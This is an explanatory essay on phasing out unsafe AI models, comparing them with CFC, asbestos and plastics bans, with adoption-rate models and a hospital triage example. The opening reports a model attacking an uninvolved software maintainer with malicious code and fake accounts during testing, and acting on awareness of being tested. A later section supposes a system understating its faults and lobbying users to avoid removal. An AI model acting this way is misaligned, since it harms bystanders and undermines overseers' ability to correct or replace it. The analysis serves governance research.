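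Testing can supply evidence before a model harms anyone. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) describes a near miss during its own hacking tests in July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test, submitting malicious code to a software project and creating fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Nobody was harmed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. The model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other providers gave similar results.

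A clean test result is less informative, because models increasingly recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses the company's audit of a later model, Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, signs inside the model linked its awareness of a test to a choice it made. Anthropic said little about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation.

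### Would anything else do the job?

An AI model is usually replaced with another AI model, as when the Pentagon replaced Claude. This is quick, but it risks regrettable substitution if the new model has the same fault, and the similar results across providers suggest that it might.

Older software can still handle work that follows fixed rules, such as checking whether a form is complete. For some tasks, a narrower model can replace a general one and avoid some of its risks. A model that only reads X-rays, for example, cannot write malicious code. Commenters on *What does it take to ban a thing?*, an online post about past bans, debate how far this could go. One hopes that narrow AI will bring so many benefits that people will see no need to risk anything more general. Another replies that no clear line separates narrow AI from general AI, and that companies will have strong reasons to convince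 themselves that their models are still narrow.

Human labour is the most familiar substitute for AI, but it can deteriorate while AI is doing the work. Refiners, by contrast, kept the ability to make unleaded petrol while they sold leaded. The Polish doctors who found fewer growths without AI after their clinics adopted it may have lost some of their skill. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) models this problem. In the model, each organisation gains from AI assistance now but gives too little weight to society's later need for people who can deal with unfamiliar problems. It therefore adopts more AI than would be best for society, and beyond a certain level of use, human ability collapses instead of declining gradually. The model also allows for moderate use that benefits everyone. Because the result is theoretical, it does not establish the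 level of use at which ability would collapse among doctors or bank staff.

### Few developers, many copies

Only a few companies develop the most capable models, and they depend on a small number of chip makers. The CFC industry was similarly concentrated. *What does it take to ban a thing?* quotes a source saying that 18 companies made most of the world's supply in the early 1980s. A government that controlled advanced chips could slow the training of new models and limit large hosting services, but it would have much less effect on a published model that people already run on their own machines.

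AI companies' incentives resemble DuPont's only in part. CFCs made up about 3 per cent of DuPont's sales, whereas AI models are the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer with a safer model could still profit from a rule that removed its rivals' unsafe ones, as DuPont expected higher margins on CFC replacements. A ban on all general-purpose AI would leave that developer with no replacement to sell.

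Removing a hosted model is like ending leaded petrol. An open-weight model is more like a lead pipe, except that users can also copy the model easily. Even after a hosted model is removed, some of its effects remain, including the programs it wrote and the decisions organisations made with it.

The European Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model, so rules for hosted models are enforceable at least in Europe. No comparable authority could enforce a worldwide ban on AI.

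### What the chemical cases did not involve

Some chemicals had thousands of uses, but each use was fairly stable and could be listed. A single AI model can write a discharge letter, test a program for weaknesses and give legal advice, and users keep finding new jobs for it. This makes it hard to draw up exemptions in advance. No manufacturer could make asbestos safe to drill but otherwise unchanged, but an AI provider can sometimes block one use of a model and leave the rest, as Anthropic did when it added a filter to Fable 5.

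Military and economic rivalry is another difference. Rich countries could give up CFCs without fearing that an enemy would gain an advantage by keeping them. *What does it take to ban a thing?* quotes an argument that armies accepted a ban on poison gas largely because gas worked poorly, killing about 91,000 soldiers in the First World War, less than a tenth of the total. The United States, China, Russia and India have not joined the treaties against landmines and cluster bombs, which their armies consider useful. By that reasoning, governments will be reluctant to give up AI that helps them fight or grow richer. They would have more reason to give it up if it also endangered its users, as gas did when the wind changed.

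AI models also change much faster than chemicals. Restricting one PFAS in the EU takes five years on average, while Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 in about five months. By the time a regulator finished studying a model, few people might still be using it. Rapid turnover helps if each version is safer than the one before, because users switch to it without a removal programme, but not if every version comes from the same flawed training method.

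The most serious difference between AI and the nine hazards is that the first clear sign of danger from AI could be a catastrophe. The nine hazards did great damage, but people could measure the early harm and still limit what followed. The Antarctic ozone hole came closest to an exception, yet governments still had time to agree a treaty. If an AI disaster might come without warning, governments would have to act on theory and test results alone. Some governments restricted CFC sprays on the basis of a prediction, but this is a weak precedent for giving up something valuable, because hydrocarbon propellants were cheaper anyway.

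A misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues something its developers and users did not intend, might also influence decisions about its own removal. If a company used the system to summarise complaints, check other software or advise on whether to replace it, the system could understate its own faults or make a replacement look worse. It could also appeal for support to users who have grown attached to it. With lead and asbestos, only people could influence the decision, though some of the materials' defenders were powerful. The July incident is only indirect evidence for this concern, because it shows that a model can put pressure on a person who stands in its way, but Mythos 5 was not trying to avoid withdrawal. A sensible precaution would be to base removal decisions on records and tests that the system cannot alter, and to have people or unrelated software review them.

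### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for slow adoption

It may be better to adopt a technology slowly if it could be hard to remove. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, analyse this choice for an economy with many sectors. Each sector can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that grows faster but may cause a disaster. After a disaster, some sectors can switch back, while others are stuck with the new technology and its damage.

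In a simple version of the model, a sector should adopt when this year's gain is greater than the expected loss:

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − G)]

N and O are the sector's output with the new and old technologies, which grow at rates G and g. On the right, μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The bracket adds up the lasting loss for a sector that is stuck, which is the output it would have had from the old technology plus damage of δ times its new output. The discount rate, ρ, gives less weight to later years.

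Waiting has value because each year without a disaster lowers μ, so a sector that waits can decide with better information. A sector that adopts now may be unable to reverse its decision later. The model assumes that people learn at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology, and that using it does not make a disaster more likely. In the main version, damage in every sector is at least as large as the new technology's output.

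Acemoglu and Lensman's example starts with a 20 per cent chance of disaster. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average and leaves half the adopting sectors stuck, with damage of one to five times their output. The old technology grows at 2 per cent a year and the discount rate is 4 per cent. The formula gives the share of sectors that should have adopted. The final column changes their example so that only a tenth of adopting sectors get stuck.

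| Years without a disaster | Belief that one is coming | New technology grows 2.6% a year | Grows 3.8% a year | Grows 2.6%, a tenth get stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% | 78% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% | 100% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With faster growth, adoption starts a little sooner but takes almost 60 years to finish instead of about 40. It takes longer because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because a short delay matters less when most of the benefit lies far in the future.

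These results depend heavily on the assumed values. The two technologies start out equally good, so waiting has no disadvantage at first. If damage is smaller than the new technology's output, adoption should be faster when growth is faster. The chance of getting stuck matters at least as much. When it falls from a half to a tenth, the share of sectors that should have adopted after 20 years rises from 3 to 78 per cent.

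In the model, private companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. In one example, damage of four times output costs the company twice its output. With growth of 2.6 per cent, every sector then adopts by about year 31 instead of year 43. A tax that differs by sector could correct this. A simpler policy would keep the technology out of the sectors where it could do the most damage until the risk looks low.

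Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that some harms appear only when people use a technology. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 30 per cent chance that it also does damage of 4. The expected value is negative, at 1 − (0.3 × 4) = −0.2 per period. But using it everywhere for one period would reveal whether it is harmful. If society can then stop, and counts the second period at 90 per cent, the total is positive:

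−0.2 + (0.9 × 0.7 × 1) = 0.43

If society cannot stop, the total is −0.2 + (0.9 × −0.2) = −0.38. Faster adoption can therefore be right when it is reversible and people learn from use. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small experiments, which can reveal harm while people can still limit the damage.

Both models could mislead people about a hazard with a long latency. Insulation workers had fewer deaths than expected in their first 20 years of exposure to asbestos. Someone who initially saw a 20 per cent chance that asbestos was hazardous and used the table's rule would have lowered that estimate to 8 per cent just before the cancers began to appear.

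*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning from use with learning over time. It recommends that regulators limit how far a company can scale up a technology in each period and adjust the limit as evidence arrives. In the paper's model, this policy gives the best guaranteed result even if the company knows more than the regulator and cares less about the harm. A company that chooses to go slower than the limit does society no harm, because going slower keeps the option of stopping. It also gives time to develop safeguards. The paper does not specify a limit for any real AI system.

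### CFCs or plastics?

In the discussion of *What does it take to ban a thing?*, one commenter calls CFCs "the most hopeful precedent" for restricting AI, but notes that manufacturers could replace CFCs with reasonably profitable products and thinks AI has no such replacement. Another argues that chemists already knew workable refrigerants had to exist, because there were only so many possible molecules, and that they only had to learn to make them in quantity. A third asks whether any government has ever held back a hugely profitable technology when the next best option offered less than 90 per cent of its value.

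The history of CFCs partly answers these objections. Most of the work on CFC substitutes came after the Montreal Protocol, so regulation might produce a safe alternative to today's AI even though none is ready now. But DuPont already had promising candidates before the Protocol, and nobody has shown that a safe AI system could do everything an unsafe one can. The exemption for DDT in malaria control also supports the objections.

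The CFC phase-out is a better precedent for withdrawing one kind of unsafe AI model than for withdrawing AI altogether, because safer models would be the profitable substitute. To have substitutes ready, Gans proposes funding different AI designs even when one dominates the market. Otherwise, the leading design may be too far ahead for anyone to switch by the time harm appears.

Just Security's *AI is the New Plastics. Can We Govern it Better?* compares AI with synthetic plastics instead. Inventors first used plastic to replace scarce ivory in billiard balls, and within a century it was in packaging, clothes, medical equipment and weapons. Scientists noticed plastic debris in the Sargasso Sea in 1972, but American rules remain piecemeal. A 2015 law, for example, banned only tiny plastic beads in some products, and the EPA's 2024 strategy on plastic pollution is not binding.

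The comparison with plastic identifies a weakness in the hopeful view. People cannot choose to avoid AI they do not notice, as shoppers could with CFC sprays. According to Just Security, almost 65 per cent of Americans do not recognise when they are using AI, and some companies build it into products with no way to turn it off. The article recommends regulating each use by its risk, as the EU does, and teaching people to recognise AI. This supports setting limits early more than it supports a phase-out. The comparison is less accurate about removal, since plastic stays in the sea for decades, while a provider can switch off a hosted model in an evening.

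### Withdrawing an unsafe model from a hospital

Suppose ten hospitals share an AI model that sorts 12,000 patient messages a day into urgent and routine. About 240 are urgent, and after an update the model wrongly marks six of those as routine each day. Switching off an unsafe model like this one can also be dangerous.

Without the model, nurses would have to read every message. At three minutes each, that would take 600 hours a day, or 100 nurses working six hours each. The hospitals have only 30 nurses free, who could read 3,600 messages a day. The other 8,400 would wait, including about 168 urgent ones. A day's wait may do less harm than a wrong label, but the backlog would grow daily. The hospitals might reasonably decide to keep using a model they know is faulty.

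Now suppose the hospitals have kept older software that handles appointment and repeat-prescription requests, which make up half the messages and are almost never urgent. Reading the remaining 6,000 takes 50 nurses. If 20 more nurses have kept up their training, the hospitals can switch off the model and still read every message the same day.

| Step, one after another | Days if unprepared | Days if prepared | What saves the time |
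|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the fault | 14 | 2 | Logs showing the model version, and staff reports of near misses |
| Find every system that uses the model | 21 | 1 | An up-to-date inventory |
| Move the work to staff and older software | 10 | 1 | Trained staff and regular practice |
| Test and connect another model | 60 | 15 | A second supplier and a ready set of test cases |
| **Total** | **105** | **19** | |

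The faulty model stays in use until the third step is finished, after 45 days without preparation or 4 days with it. At six errors a day, it would mislabel 270 urgent messages without preparation and 24 with it. The second supplier saves the most time overall but prevents none of these errors. If patient safety is the aim, the inventory, the logs and the trained staff should come first. The hospitals must also use the logs to find patients whose messages were already mislabelled, because switching the model off does not help them.

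Payment systems allow less time for human review. Suppose a bank uses AI to check 5 million payments a day for fraud. If it withdrew the model, it would need about 560 people to review 1 per cent of payments at four minutes each, or about 56 to review only the riskiest 0.1 per cent. Fixed rules would have to screen everything else, perhaps with lower limits on transfers, and the bank would have to accept some extra fraud or delay. If many banks used the same model, they would all need a replacement at once, and a second AI supplier might not have enough capacity.

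Hospitals and banks can make withdrawal easier by introducing AI on a small scale first. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator either allow release or require a limited trial, then use the results to approve or withdraw the system. More than 50 financial regulators already run similar trials for new products. In the hospital example, one hospital would need only 10 nurses to handle its 1,200 messages if the model failed. The group could add hospitals only as fast as it could cover their work without AI. Its 30 available nurses could cover three hospitals, and it would need the older software or more trained staff before adding a fourth.

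These preparations lower the chance of getting stuck with a harmful AI system, so in Acemoglu and Lensman's model they also justify earlier adoption. But they cost money every year, and a hospital that trains 20 extra nurses will look less efficient than one that does not, at least until an AI system fails. Regulators or insurers may therefore have to require such preparations.
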